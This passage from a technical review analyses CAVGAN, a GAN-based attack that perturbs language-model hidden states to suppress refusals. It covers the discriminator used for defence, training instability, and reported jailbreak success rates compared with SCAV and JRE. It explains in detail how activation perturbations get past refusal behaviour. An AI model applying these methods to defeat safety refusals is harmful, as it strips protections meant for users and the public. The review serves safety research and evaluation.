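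If a perfect attack gave the perturbed states exactly the same distribution as the harmless ones, and the original harmful states lay elsewhere, then $p_{\text{gen}} = p_{\text{harmless}}$ and $p_{\text{harmful}} = 0$ at any harmless state, so the discriminator would output one half there. At the original harmful states it would output one. It would still recognize every undisguised harmful request, but it could not tell a disguised one from a harmless one. A threshold of one half would flag every harmless request, because Li and colleagues' rule treats an output equal to the threshold as harmful. Any higher threshold would miss every disguised request.

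Without a limit on the perturbation, training pushes the generator toward this outcome. In a region where harmless states are common but perturbed ones are rare, the best discriminator's output is low, so the generator can reduce its loss by moving more perturbed states there. This raises the output in that region, and the movement stops only when the output is equally low everywhere the perturbed states go. If the original harmful states lie elsewhere, that happens when the perturbed and harmless distributions match.

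The closest published result is in *Anomaly Detection by Leveraging Incomplete Anomalous Knowledge with Anomaly-Aware Bidirectional GANs* (Tian, Su and Yin, 2022), which addresses detecting anomalies when examples of only a few kinds are available. The discriminator is trained to output one for normal samples and zero for known anomalies and generated samples. The loss uses squared errors instead of logarithms, but the best discriminator still outputs the probability that a sample is normal. Subtracting that probability from one and replacing "normal" with "harmless" gives the formula above. The paper proves that the generated samples end up matching the normal data if normal samples and known anomalies never overlap.

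They designed their system to supply measures such as reconstruction error, which is the difference between a sample and the generator's best copy of it. These measures need a generator that matches normal data, so the match does no damage in their system. CAVGAN's defence instead uses the discriminator itself.

Harmful and harmless hidden states may also overlap, as Gao and colleagues claimed for Vicuna-7B. In that case, CAVGAN's training would no longer stop at a perfect match. The discriminator's output is already raised wherever unperturbed harmful states lie, so the generator does better by sending fewer perturbed states there. CAVGAN does not adjust for this distortion, but Tian and colleagues removed it by giving the known anomalies a target halfway between those for normal and generated samples. They proved that the match then holds even with overlap.

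*Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes the same loss of detection ability. Early in training, the generator's samples are nearly random and the discriminator's boundary lies far from the normal data. As the samples improve, the boundary tightens around that data and the discriminator becomes a better detector. If training continues until the samples match the normal data, the discriminator's output approaches one half and its performance declines. The paper's method regularizes the generator to counteract this.

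*Good Semi-supervised Learning that Requires a Bad GAN* (2017) considers classifiers that have several ordinary classes and a separate class for generated samples. According to the paper, training such a classifier against a perfect generator makes it no better on new data than training on the labelled examples alone. CAVGAN's discriminator has no separate class for generated states, which puts it in a worse position. If it had separate outputs for harmless, harmful and disguised states, even a perfect attack would preserve the ratio between the harmful and harmless outputs. Because it has only one output, every perturbed state that lands among the harmless ones makes it assign nearby states a higher probability of being harmful.

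### Why a perfect attack is unlikely

All of this assumes that the generator can move harmful states anywhere, but a limit on the perturbation prevents that. If the nearest harmless state is beyond the limit, the perturbed state falls short of it, and the discriminator can learn to recognize the region where it ends up. CAVGAN's limit is indirect and possibly loose, but the generator's small size and few training examples also restrict it.

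Experience with other GANs suggests that the generator rarely matches the data perfectly, even when nothing limits its output. *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection* (2020) argues that in practice the generator often fails to match the data, so the discriminator does not end up guessing. It keeps learning to give low scores to the generator's flawed samples, which also lowers the scores of similar anomalies.

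Liu and Xiang (2020), in *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?*, reached a similar conclusion for discriminators that learn from both labelled data and generated samples. In their analysis, the best discriminator classifies the labelled data perfectly, but the generator would match the true data only if the objective reached a theoretical maximum that it cannot reach in practice. Training should therefore produce a good discriminator and an imperfect generator. This conclusion may not fully apply to CAVGAN, because their discriminator separates generated samples from every real class, while CAVGAN's groups them with one of the real classes.

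An imperfect generator also limits the discriminator, which learns to recognize that particular generator's failures. These may have little in common with other ways of disguising a request. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (2018) quotes a warning from the inventor of GANs that a discriminator "is not a generalized detector of weird things". It distinguishes real data from the output of one generator, so it helps to detect anomalies only if the generator's samples resemble them. The formula for $D^*$ leads to the same conclusion, because the discriminator's output doesn't affect the loss at points where all three densities are zero. If a hand-written jailbreak prompt produces a hidden state at such a point, the output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

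### An example on a line

A case with one dimension shows how the discriminator's boundary moves away from the refusal boundary. Suppose that a hidden state is a single number, that all harmful requests are at $-2$ and all harmless ones at $2$, and that the model refuses below $0$ and answers above it. The discriminator's output, the probability of harmful, is

$$D(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4(h - t)}}$$

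where $t$ is its threshold, the point at which the output is one half.

At the start, the generator adds nothing. The discriminator only has to separate $-2$ from $2$, and the safest threshold is halfway between them, at $0$. The model's own switch point is also at $0$, but only by coincidence.

If the perturbation limit allows a step of at most $3$, the generator can move the harmful states from $-2$ to $1$, close to the harmless ones at $2$. The discriminator's output at $1$ is 0.02, so it classifies the disguised requests as harmless, and the model answers them. When the discriminator trains again, it has to separate the harmless states at $2$ from the harmful ones at $-2$ and $1$. Any threshold between $1$ and $2$ does this. With the threshold halfway between them, at $1.5$, the discriminator's output at $1$ rises to 0.88, but the model has not changed and still answers the disguised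 requests.

| Position of the disguised requests | Discriminator's threshold after training | Its output on them (probability of harmful) | Model's reply to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-2$ (no perturbation) | $0$ | Nearly 1 | Refusal |
| $1$ (step of 3) | $1.5$ | 0.88 | Answer |
| $2$ (step of 4) | None separates them from harmless requests | One half | Answer |

The last row shows what would happen if the limit allowed a step of $4$ and the discriminator trained to its optimum. An attack on this model needs a step of more than $2$ to get an answer, but a perfect disguise needs a step of $4$. With a step between $2$ and $4$, the attack succeeds and the discriminator can still detect it. A method can therefore have both a strong attack and a useful detector, as Li and colleagues report for CAVGAN, but only if something stops the generator before it reaches the harmless states.

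After the generator's step to $1$, the discriminator classifies everything between $0$ and $1.5$ as harmful, although the model would answer all of it. Its threshold is off by $1.5$ as an estimate of the refusal boundary, but this error makes it a better defence. A detector whose boundary matched the refusal boundary would flag only requests the model would refuse anyway, and a defence is useful for those it would have answered.

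A larger problem is that neither network's loss depends on the model's switch point, so the losses can be identical for a model on which the attack always works and one on which it never does. Suppose that the model refuses everything below $1.8$ instead of $0$. The states and their labels are the same, so the training is too. The generator still moves the harmful states to $1$ and fools the original discriminator, but the model refuses all of them.

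### The missing term for refusal

The same is true in thousands of dimensions. The losses depend on hidden states, the labels of requests, and the outputs of the two networks, but not on whether the language model refuses. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe their GAN as learning the model's internal "security judgment boundary", and credit their defence's results to how closely it fits that boundary. Xu and colleagues had already described their probe similarly, as estimating the probability that the model considers a request malicious, although they trained it on whether the request was malicious.

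The white-box form of AdvGAN avoids this gap because one term of its generator's loss is computed from the target classifier. CAVGAN has no equivalent term.

The language model's behaviour affects CAVGAN at one point, when Li and colleagues choose a layer by how well the attack works on held-out requests. This can rule out layers where crossing the discriminator's boundary has little effect on refusals. The check is coarse because it only selects among a few dozen layers and cannot correct the boundary within any of them.

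Training the discriminator on observed refusals would be a more direct remedy, but it can fail if the examples are poorly chosen. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a linear probe to predict refusal in models that reason before they answer. It used harmful requests that the model had refused as examples of refusal and harmless requests as examples of non-refusal, so a probe could reach high accuracy by detecting only whether a request was harmful.

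*Safety for Whom?* (2026) studies the refusal boundary using pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. Training on such pairs would at least keep a discriminator from relying on topic to detect harm.

A high attack success rate would also not show where the refusal boundary is, only that many perturbed states have crossed it. On the line, the attack that moved harmful states to $1$ succeeded every time, but the discriminator trained against it had a threshold of $1.5$.

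## Why the training is unstable

GAN training rarely reaches its theoretical equilibrium. The generator's gradient may vanish, the two networks may keep adjusting to each other without converging, or the generator may produce the same output for every input. Researchers know these failures mostly from work on images. Working with a language model's hidden states makes some of them worse, but others matter less for an attack than for image generation.

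### Vanishing gradients

The generator stops learning where the discriminator's gradient is close to zero. Write $s$ for the discriminator's output on a perturbed state, here the probability of harmless, and $a$ for its logit, the unbounded number that the network's last step turns into a probability:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

In the original objective of Goodfellow and colleagues, the generator minimizes $\log(1-s)$, whose derivative with respect to the logit $a$ is $-s$. In practice, they recommended minimizing $-\log s$ instead, which has the derivative $-(1-s)$ and is called the non-saturating loss. If the discriminator gives a perturbed state a 0.01 probability of being harmless, the gradient on the logit has size 0.01 under the original loss and 0.99 under the non-saturating loss. The two gradients have the same sign, but the original loss gives the smallest gradient when the generator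 is doing worst. CAVGAN's published generator loss is the non-saturating one if $D$ is the probability of harmless and the original one if $D$ is the probability of harmful.

In the one-dimensional example, with harmful requests at $-2$, harmless ones at $2$ and the discriminator's threshold at $0$, the discriminator assigns an undisguised harmful state a probability of about 0.0003 of being harmless. The gradient at that state is about 3,000 times larger under the non-saturating loss than under the saturating loss.

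However, the gradient that reaches the generator also depends on the slope of the discriminator's logit at the perturbed state. If the discriminator is flat there, changing the generator's loss does not fix the problem. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that when real and generated samples occupy separate regions, or thin surfaces that don't line up exactly, there is a discriminator that classifies the samples perfectly and whose output is constant around nearly all of them.

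They then tested an image GAN at three stages of its training, each time freezing the generator and training a discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 steps.

The non-saturating loss failed differently. Its gradient is the slope of $s$ divided by $s$, so when both are close to zero, tiny errors in either can produce large random gradients. In the same test, the gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, except when the GAN had already converged. Updating the generator with these gradients made the images worse.

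Hidden states come close to meeting the conditions of the proof. Probes already separate harmful from harmless requests well in the middle layers, where CAVGAN works best. With at most 300 training states, including the perturbed ones, a flat surface can also almost always separate the harmless states from all the others, however closely the perturbed states resemble harmless ones. A discriminator trained for long enough can find such a surface, and the generator may then have little to learn from.

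The perturbed states probably never coincide with natural ones either. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector almost surely gives a hidden state that no prompt produces. The mismatch probably matters less in practice, because a discriminator trained briefly on a few hundred examples can't exploit arbitrarily small differences.

CAVGAN's generator starts from a real hidden state instead of noise, which should make the problem easier. That state already has much in common with the hidden states of harmless requests, so the generator has less to learn.

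### Continuous states and discrete tokens

CAVGAN also avoids a gradient problem that affects GANs for text. Suppose a text generator gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and picks the more likely one. Lowering 0.6 to 0.59 leaves the text unchanged, so the discriminator's output doesn't change and the gradient is zero. Lowering it below 0.5 abruptly switches the text to the other token, and the gradient is undefined at that jump. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the result is still one token or the other.

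One workaround is to feed the discriminator a weighted mixture of token vectors during training, though the mixture isn't text. Another is reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for the finished text. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works for attacks. An attacker language model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a classifier estimates how likely the reply is to be toxic. Training then makes high-scoring prompts more likely, without passing a gradient through the tokens.

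CAVGAN only adds one vector to another, so a small change in the generator's weights makes a small change in the perturbed state, and the discriminator's gradient passes through the addition unchanged. However, the resulting state may not correspond to any prompt.

### Cycling

When a network trains on a single loss, a small enough gradient step lowers that loss. In a GAN, each network's step also changes the other's loss, so both can follow their gradients correctly and still make no progress.

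The standard illustration is the game $f(x,y) = xy$, in which one player changes $x$ to lower the product and the other changes $y$ to raise it. The equilibrium is at $(0,0)$. If both players move at the same time with step size $\eta$, then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t$$

Squaring and adding these equations gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

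With steps of 0.1, the players move from $(1,1)$ to $(0.9, 1.1)$, and their squared distance from the equilibrium rises from 2 to 2.02. Each step multiplies the squared distance by 1.01, so after 100 steps it is 2.7 times its starting value. With smaller steps, the players still spiral outward, but more slowly.

Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, compared this with alternating updates, in which the second player responds to the first player's new position. With alternating updates, the players' first step takes them from $(1,1)$ to $(0.9, 1.09)$. The quantity $x^2 + y^2 - 0.1xy$ stays at 1.9, so they keep going around the equilibrium, about once every 63 steps, without spiraling outward or reaching it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes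 that practitioners widely use alternating updates for GANs.

The same thing happens in a real but minimal GAN. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) put all the real data at 0 and used a generator that outputs a single number and a discriminator whose logit is a linear function of its input. If the generator's number is too high, the discriminator's slope pushes it down. The slope is steepest when the number reaches 0, so the generator overshoots and the discriminator's slope must reverse.

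They trace this to data that occupy only a thin part of the space. Once the generator has matched such data, nothing in the loss drives the discriminator's slope to zero, and the remaining slope pushes the generator away again. CAVGAN has no protection from this instability, because its few hundred hidden states occupy a very thin part of a space with thousands of dimensions.

I expect CAVGAN's labelled harmful requests to dampen the cycling but not prevent it. The minimal GAN's discriminator can reverse its slope, but CAVGAN's has to keep classifying the original harmful states as harmful. Suppose the generator overshoots the harmless states on the line and lands at $3$. The discriminator then has to classify $-2$ and $3$ as harmful but $2$ as harmless. A linear discriminator can't do this, but a four-layer network can. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the generator can also go around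 the harmless states in directions that the labelled examples don't cover.

If the networks cycle, CAVGAN's results depend on when training stops. The generator that attacks best and the discriminator that detects best may come from different training rounds.

### Mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a generator gives nearly the same output for every input. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the discriminator's use of a single boundary to separate all the real samples from all the generated ones. The generator can then lower its loss by moving every sample just across that boundary, without having to cover the variety of the real data.

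The non-saturating loss may add to the problem. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that with an optimal discriminator in an ordinary GAN, its gradient equals that of

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_g, p_{\text{data}})$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence and KL is another measure of the difference between two distributions. This KL term heavily penalizes samples where real data are rare, but it costs the generator very little to ignore whole regions where they are common.

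An image generator that collapses to drawing the same face every time is useless, but collapse may not weaken an attack on a language model. Arditi and colleagues stopped most refusals in many chat models by removing one direction, the same for every request. If the boundary is flat, the shortest way across it is in the same direction from every point, and only the distance varies. *Genesis Steering* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, a single vector calculated from average hidden states gives the shortest route to the decision boundary. A generator that had learned the ideal attack on a flat boundary would therefore look almost collapsed.

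If the generator's perturbations for different requests point in clearly different directions, and each works better on its own request than on others, the boundary is probably curved or the model has several refusal mechanisms. If they all point the same way, either the boundary is nearly flat or training collapsed. Li and colleagues don't report how much their perturbations differ, though calculating the angles between them would be enough to show this.

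CAVGAN's generator could also collapse in a way that does damage the attack. It could move every state to the same point $c$ by outputting $G(h) = c - h$, rather than adding the same vector to every state. The perturbations would all differ, but the perturbed states would carry no information about the request. If $c$ lies among the harmless states, this may fool the discriminator just as well. Only the limit on the perturbation discourages this collapse, and it does so indirectly.

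Even when collapse is otherwise harmless, it limits what the discriminator learns. If every disguised request moves by the same vector, the discriminator trains on only one displaced copy of the harmful states and no examples of other ways across the refusal boundary. This would matter a great deal if Gao and colleagues are right that jailbreaks leave the harmful region in many directions.

The best evidence that variety helps comes from attacks written as text. Lee and colleagues found that attacker models trained with reinforcement learning often wrote small sets of similar prompts, even with a reward for novelty, or wrote varied prompts that didn't work. Their method trains the attacker to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its score, instead of searching for the single best one. When they trained target models to refuse the resulting prompts, the models also resisted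 attacks from the other methods. A detector might benefit similarly from training on varied perturbations, but a generator that produces one perturbation per request is poorly suited to provide them.

### CAVGAN with more training data

The only published evidence of instability in CAVGAN itself is a small experiment in which Li and colleagues varied the number of training samples. They attacked Qwen2.5-7B with 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They do not name the judge for this experiment.

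| Training samples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 66% |
| 60 | 82% |
| 80 | 96% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 120 | 95% |
| 150 | 91% |

They offer two explanations for the decline after 100 samples. One is that their simple networks can extract only a limited amount of information from complex data. The other is that more samples mean more training, and GANs fluctuate in the later stages of training.

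The first explanation is hard to believe. The generator has tens of millions of weights, far more than it needs to fit 150 examples, and a network that had reached its limit should level off, not get worse. Fluctuation is more plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training. Li and colleagues could have separated them by keeping the number of updates fixed as they added samples.

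The decline may also be noise. A success rate of 98% means two failures among 100 requests, and 91% means nine. The 95% confidence intervals are about 93% to 99% and 84% to 95%, which overlap. These intervals account only for chance in which requests were tested. Training adds more variation, because the networks start from random weights and the choice of training requests affects what they learn. *Genesis Steering* found that the choice of examples changes how well steering vectors work, independently of the method used to compute them. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so readers can't tell from the table whether a second run with 150 samples would reach 91% again or 98%.

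The rise from 66% to 96% is much too large to be due to chance variation in the test requests. It suggests that the attack needs about 80 samples, at least on this model, but a single run at each size is weak evidence for the exact number.

### Perturbation size, layers and text quality

An attack on hidden states fails if the perturbation is too small to stop the refusal, or so large that the model can no longer write sensible text. The generator's loss doesn't depend on the model's reply, so it doesn't detect either problem.

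In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off with 1.4 million replies. They steered three small language models toward 150 concepts, such as using emojis or adopting a persona, by adding a vector of varying strength to the hidden states. A grading model, GPT-5-nano, labelled each reply as lacking the concept, showing it coherently, or no longer answering the prompt coherently. Its labels agreed well with those of three human annotators on a sample of 600 replies.

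As the vector's strength rose, more replies contained the concept but more were also incoherent, so the success rate first rose and then fell. Averaged over all strengths, the success rate was only 11% to 23%, depending on the model and the method. For some concepts, the replies went almost directly from showing no effect to being nonsense, while other concepts had a wide range of workable strengths. This range varied less between prompts than between concepts.

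These concepts concern style, topic and persona, so the workable range for suppressing refusals could be wider. If it also varies from request to request, a generator that adjusts the length of its perturbation has an advantage over one fixed vector. But the generator would have to learn the right length from a discriminator that is never given the reply.

The discriminator helps somewhat to limit the length of the perturbation, because it trains on the perturbed states. A fixed linear probe always scores a longer push in the right direction as more harmless. CAVGAN's discriminator can learn to classify states far beyond the harmless ones as disguised requests, which favors shorter pushes. This works only if training is stable enough for the discriminator to keep up with the generator. Li and colleagues attribute most of the gap between their attack and the stronger SCAV to SCAV's more explicit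 control of length.

The effect of a perturbation also depends on the layer it is applied to. In Li and colleagues' experiments, perturbing early layers preserved the quality of the text but rarely produced a successful attack. Perturbing late layers kept the keyword-based success rate fairly high, but the replies contained many repeated and meaningless characters. Li and colleagues don't give figures for each layer.

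The repetition in late layers probably comes from how the model scores tokens. It multiplies the final hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every possible next token. Ignoring the normalization before that step, adding a perturbation $\delta$ to $h$ changes the scores from $Wh$ to $Wh + W\delta$. If the attack adds much the same perturbation at each generated token, it raises the scores of the same tokens every time, regardless of the preceding text. When the attack perturbs a middle layer instead, the remaining layers can still combine the perturbation with the context.

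Li and colleagues conclude from the weak effect in early layers that the model's safety mechanism forms gradually across layers. Their observations also fit a mechanism that checks the request more than once. Xu and colleagues found that the probability of harm could rise again in the layers after a perturbation, and an early perturbation leaves the most layers for this to happen in. The late-layer result is mainly another reason to be cautious about keyword-based judges.

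### Stabilizing methods

One early remedy is to add random noise to everything the discriminator receives. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that noise spreads out the real and generated distributions so that they overlap, which gives the generator a gradient toward the real data. The method isn't specific to images, so it would be easy to try on hidden states.

They also proposed measuring the difference between distributions with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the generated samples would have to move to match the real ones. On the line with harmless states at $2$, the distance is 4 when the perturbed states are at $-2$ and 1 when they are at $1$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ in both cases and drops to zero only if the perturbed states land exactly on $2$, so it doesn't reflect the generator's progress.

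A Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score and limits how steeply the score can change. A gradient penalty can enforce this limit by adding a loss term that pushes the slope toward one. Spectral normalization can enforce it by dividing each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, and developers also use it with ordinary GAN losses. In the example on the line, the discriminator's logit had a slope of 4, and an undisguised harmful state had a harmless probability of 0.0003. With the slope limited to 1, that probability would be 0.12, and the gradient reaching the generator under the original loss would be about 90 times larger.

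These methods are better at supplying gradients than at stopping the cycling. Mescheder and colleagues showed that a Wasserstein GAN, with or without the usual gradient penalty, does not always converge if the discriminator gets a fixed number of updates per generator update. Noise and a penalty that pushes the discriminator's slope toward zero instead of one both lead to convergence near the equilibrium. Gidel and colleagues changed the updates instead of the loss. In their extrapolation method, each player's update uses the gradient computed one step ahead. In the game $xy$ with steps of 0.1, this multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 0.9901 at each step, so the players spiral inward.

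The most complete recent recipe is R3GAN, from Huang and colleagues. Its relativistic loss scores each generated sample against a real one, so the generator can't succeed by moving every sample across a single boundary. It also has two zero-centred gradient penalties, one on real samples and one on generated samples. Huang and colleagues tested these parts on images that each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. With a penalty on real samples only, training broke down under both the ordinary and the relativistic loss. With both penalties, the generator produced 693 of the combinations under the ordinary loss and all 1,000 under the relativistic loss.

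Huang and colleagues link the failure with one penalty to a discriminator that memorizes the real samples while its gradient on generated ones explodes. This is relevant to CAVGAN because its training sets are small. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to generate images of embryos, where training images are scarce.

Work on hidden states has adopted almost none of this. Li and colleagues report no Wasserstein loss, gradient penalty or spectral normalization, only an unspecified normalization of the generator's weights. *ARREST* (Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues, 2026) also trains a GAN on hidden states. It keeps the original, saturating generator loss but adds a reconstruction loss, which still provides a gradient when the discriminator is perfect. *Learning to Steer* (2025) uses no adversary. It calculates a steering vector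 for each training example, then trains a small network to reproduce these vectors from the input. Initializing the network's output layer with patterns found in the vectors made training more stable. No published work appears to test R3GAN's loss on hidden states.

The two zero-centred penalties look like the best candidates for CAVGAN, because they apply to any vector and leave the discriminator's output as a probability. The relativistic loss would need more adaptation. It is built on pairs of real and generated samples, and although CAVGAN's harmless requests pair naturally with its harmful ones, it is not obvious how the loss would use the undisguised harmful states. It would also train the discriminator to give relative scores, as a Wasserstein GAN does, but CAVGAN's defence needs a probability to compare with a fixed threshold.

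## How well the generated perturbations work

Despite this instability, CAVGAN's generator made language models answer most of the harmful requests in the published tests. Its success rate was close to that of SCAV, the calculated perturbation from Xu and colleagues. CAVGAN's rate depends heavily on what counts as success, and nobody has measured how much of it comes from the adversarial training.

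### The attack experiment

Li and colleagues trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and attacked three main targets: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and a Mistral model with 8 billion parameters. They tested on AdvBench and StrongREJECT, two public collections of harmful requests. Some training requests came from AdvBench, though the test used different ones, so StrongREJECT is the better check on unfamiliar requests. They added two Qwen models to see whether the attack still works on larger models.

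A program searched the replies for refusal keywords, and GPT-4o answered separate questions about each reply. Each cell below gives the AdvBench percentage, followed by the StrongREJECT percentage.

| Target | No refusal keyword | Judged unsafe | Judged to answer the request | Judged useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.98 / 98.77 | 83.88 / 79.38 | 70.41 / 69.85 | 86.73 / 87.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.78 / 99.79 | 88.38 / 83.27 | 78.16 / 80.00 | 88.38 / 93.26 |
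| Mistral-8B | 95.51 / 98.77 | 94.29 / 94.77 | 88.78 / 89.23 | 95.10 / 96.92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.63 / 97.24 | 81.53 / 80.61 | 70.96 / 70.28 | 88.84 / 89.47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94.61 / 93.85 | 85.38 / 78.91 | 81.92 / 71.88 | 92.69 / 91.29 |

The paper's abstract gives an average success rate of 88.85% without naming the judge or the test. This is the mean of the three "unsafe" rates on AdvBench for the main targets (83.88%, 88.38% and 94.29%). The corresponding mean on StrongREJECT is 85.81%. The body of the paper gives an average of 97%, which fits the keyword results on AdvBench. GPT-4o judged that only 79.12% of AdvBench replies, on average, answered the request. The success rate for the same replies is therefore 79%, 89% or 98%, depending on the measure.

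The attack worked about as well on the larger Qwen models as on the small one. All of them belong to the same family, so this tests the effect of size but gives little evidence about other designs. Of the two larger models, the 32B had the lower keyword rate on AdvBench but the higher "unsafe" rate, so which one was easier to attack depends on the judge.

### What each measure counts

A keyword judge counts garbled text, an answer to a different question, and any refusal phrased in words not on its list as successful attacks. Li and colleagues' list has 20 entries. It includes "I can't assist" and "I can't provide" but not "I can't help". Another entry, "snot ethical", is evidently a typo and will match almost nothing. Xu and colleagues used 30 entries, including the single word "unethical", so keyword rates from the two papers are not quite comparable.

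For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, the keyword rate is almost 29 percentage points higher than the "answer" rate. More than a quarter of the replies avoided every listed phrase but, according to GPT-4o's ratings, gave no information toward the request's goal.

Keyword matching can also understate an attack's success rate. Li and colleagues give an example of a reply that opens with "I cannot" but then provides unsafe content. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B-chat, RepE, an older perturbation method, scored 70% on AdvBench by keyword matching and 90% when GPT-4 judged whether the replies answered the request. Overstatement is the bigger concern for CAVGAN because perturbations easily garble a model's text.

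The "unsafe" rate comes from asking GPT-4o whether a reply meets ethical, legal and other requirements. Li and colleagues describe it as a combination of the other GPT-4o measures, but in the question they print, GPT-4o only has to judge the reply safe or unsafe. A reply can be judged unsafe without helping anyone, for instance if it is a rant, which is probably why the "unsafe" rate is higher than the "answer" rate in every row.

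The "useful" rate is harder to interpret because it is also higher than the "answer" rate in every row, yet a reply that gives no information toward the goal can hardly be useful. GPT-4o scored usefulness from 0 to 3 and was instructed never to give 0 to truly harmful content, but Li and colleagues don't state which scores count as useful. Xu and colleagues, who designed the measure, counted only the top score as useful and considered the measure stricter than the "answer" measure. Either the two groups applied it differently or GPT-4o scored inconsistently.

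Of the four measures, the "answer" rate is the closest to what people usually mean by a successful jailbreak, but it still depends on a language model's judgment. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings agreed with those of human annotators 86.52% of the time, slightly less than the annotators agreed with each other (89.14%). Li and colleagues used GPT-4o and reported no comparison with human ratings.

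### CAVGAN against two calculated perturbations

Li and colleagues compared their generator with SCAV and with JRE, which builds a perturbation from the differences between harmful and harmless hidden states and keeps only some of the dimensions. The "unsafe" rates below are again for AdvBench and then StrongREJECT.

| Target | CAVGAN | SCAV | JRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.88 / 79.38 | 87.54 / 70.92 | 70.00 / 52.33 |
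| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.38 / 83.27 | 90.65 / 88.81 | 67.00 / 66.92 |
| Mistral-8B | 94.29 / 94.77 | 78.26 / 78.05 | 65.00 / 62.13 |
| Mean | 88.85 / 85.81 | 85.48 / 79.26 | 67.33 / 60.46 |

CAVGAN has the higher mean on both tests, but on AdvBench this is only because of its result on Mistral-8B. SCAV scores higher on AdvBench for Qwen and Llama, by 3.66 and 2.27 points. Each method scores higher in three of the six comparisons. The AdvBench ranking also depends on the measure, since SCAV has the higher mean "answer" rate, at 82.69% compared with 79.12% for CAVGAN.

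CAVGAN's lead over SCAV is large on Mistral, about 16 points on each test. SCAV's replies on that model were unusually repetitive, with about 85% passing the repetition check, compared with over 99% on Qwen and Llama. This would be expected if SCAV's perturbations were too long for the model, in which case CAVGAN's lead would be due more to the length of the perturbations than to their direction. Xu and colleagues got better results with SCAV on Mistral-7B, an older model, where it got answers to 90% of AdvBench requests and 96% of StrongREJECT requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

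The smaller gaps on AdvBench may be due to chance. With about 500 test requests, each rate has a 95% margin of error of roughly three points.

CAVGAN and SCAV may not have been tested on the same requests. Li and colleagues don't give the size of the AdvBench test, but all ten of CAVGAN's AdvBench percentages for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 490. SCAV's percentages for answering, usefulness and repetition correspond to whole numbers out of 520, the size of the full AdvBench list. Perhaps Li and colleagues removed their AdvBench training requests from CAVGAN's test but not from SCAV's. This would matter little unless SCAV did unusually well or badly on the extra 30 requests.

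JRE's low scores are weaker evidence because its inventors had not released their code, so Li and colleagues had to write their own version. They tried keeping 10%, 20% and 30% of the dimensions, and 30% worked best, so a larger share might have worked even better. But Xu and colleagues also found JRE worse than SCAV on two Llama 2 models, and on the smaller one, 70% of the replies it produced had language flaws such as repetition. The reimplementation is therefore probably not the only reason for JRE's low scores.

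### The shortest step across a flat boundary

SCAV uses the formula given earlier to change hidden states, and searches only in its separate method for writing text prompts. Li and colleagues' description of SCAV as an iterative search for the best perturbation is therefore wrong for the hidden-state version.

It takes only a few lines to show that the formula gives the shortest possible step. SCAV's probe outputs the probability of harmful, and its logit is $w^\top h + b$. To lower the probability to a target $P_0$, the perturbation has to lower the logit to $s_0 = \log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}$. A perturbation $\delta$ at an angle $\theta$ to the direction $-w$ lowers the logit by $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\theta$, so its length has to be

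$$\|\delta\| = \frac{w^\top h + b - s_0}{\|w\|\cos\theta}$$

The required step is shortest when $\theta = 0$, at right angles to the probe boundary. Suppose that $w$ has length one and the probe gives a request a 99% probability of being harmful, a logit of about 4.6. Lowering the probability to 1% takes a step of about 9.2 in this direction. A step 60 degrees off has to be twice as long.

SCAV can perturb several layers. It computes a step at one layer, lets the model calculate the next layer from the changed state, and computes another step there if the probe's output is still too high. It skips layers where the probe is inaccurate. CAVGAN perturbs only one layer. Xu and colleagues had found that the estimated probability of harm can rise again after a change to a single layer, so if Li and colleagues ran SCAV in its published form, CAVGAN was at a disadvantage, which makes its near-tie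 with SCAV more impressive.

Xu and colleagues tested SCAV on seven open models, using 50 requests each from AdvBench and StrongREJECT. GPT-4 judged that the models answered an average of 91.71% of the AdvBench requests and 92.86% of the StrongREJECT requests. Human annotators judged that Llama-2-7B-chat answered 100% and 96%, respectively. The attack also worked on a version of Llama-2-7B-chat that other researchers had trained to unlearn harmful knowledge. It succeeded on 97.34% of AdvBench requests as measured by keywords, and the replies had an average harmfulness score of 4.72 out of 5. The unlearning apparently made the knowledge harder to reach but did not remove it.

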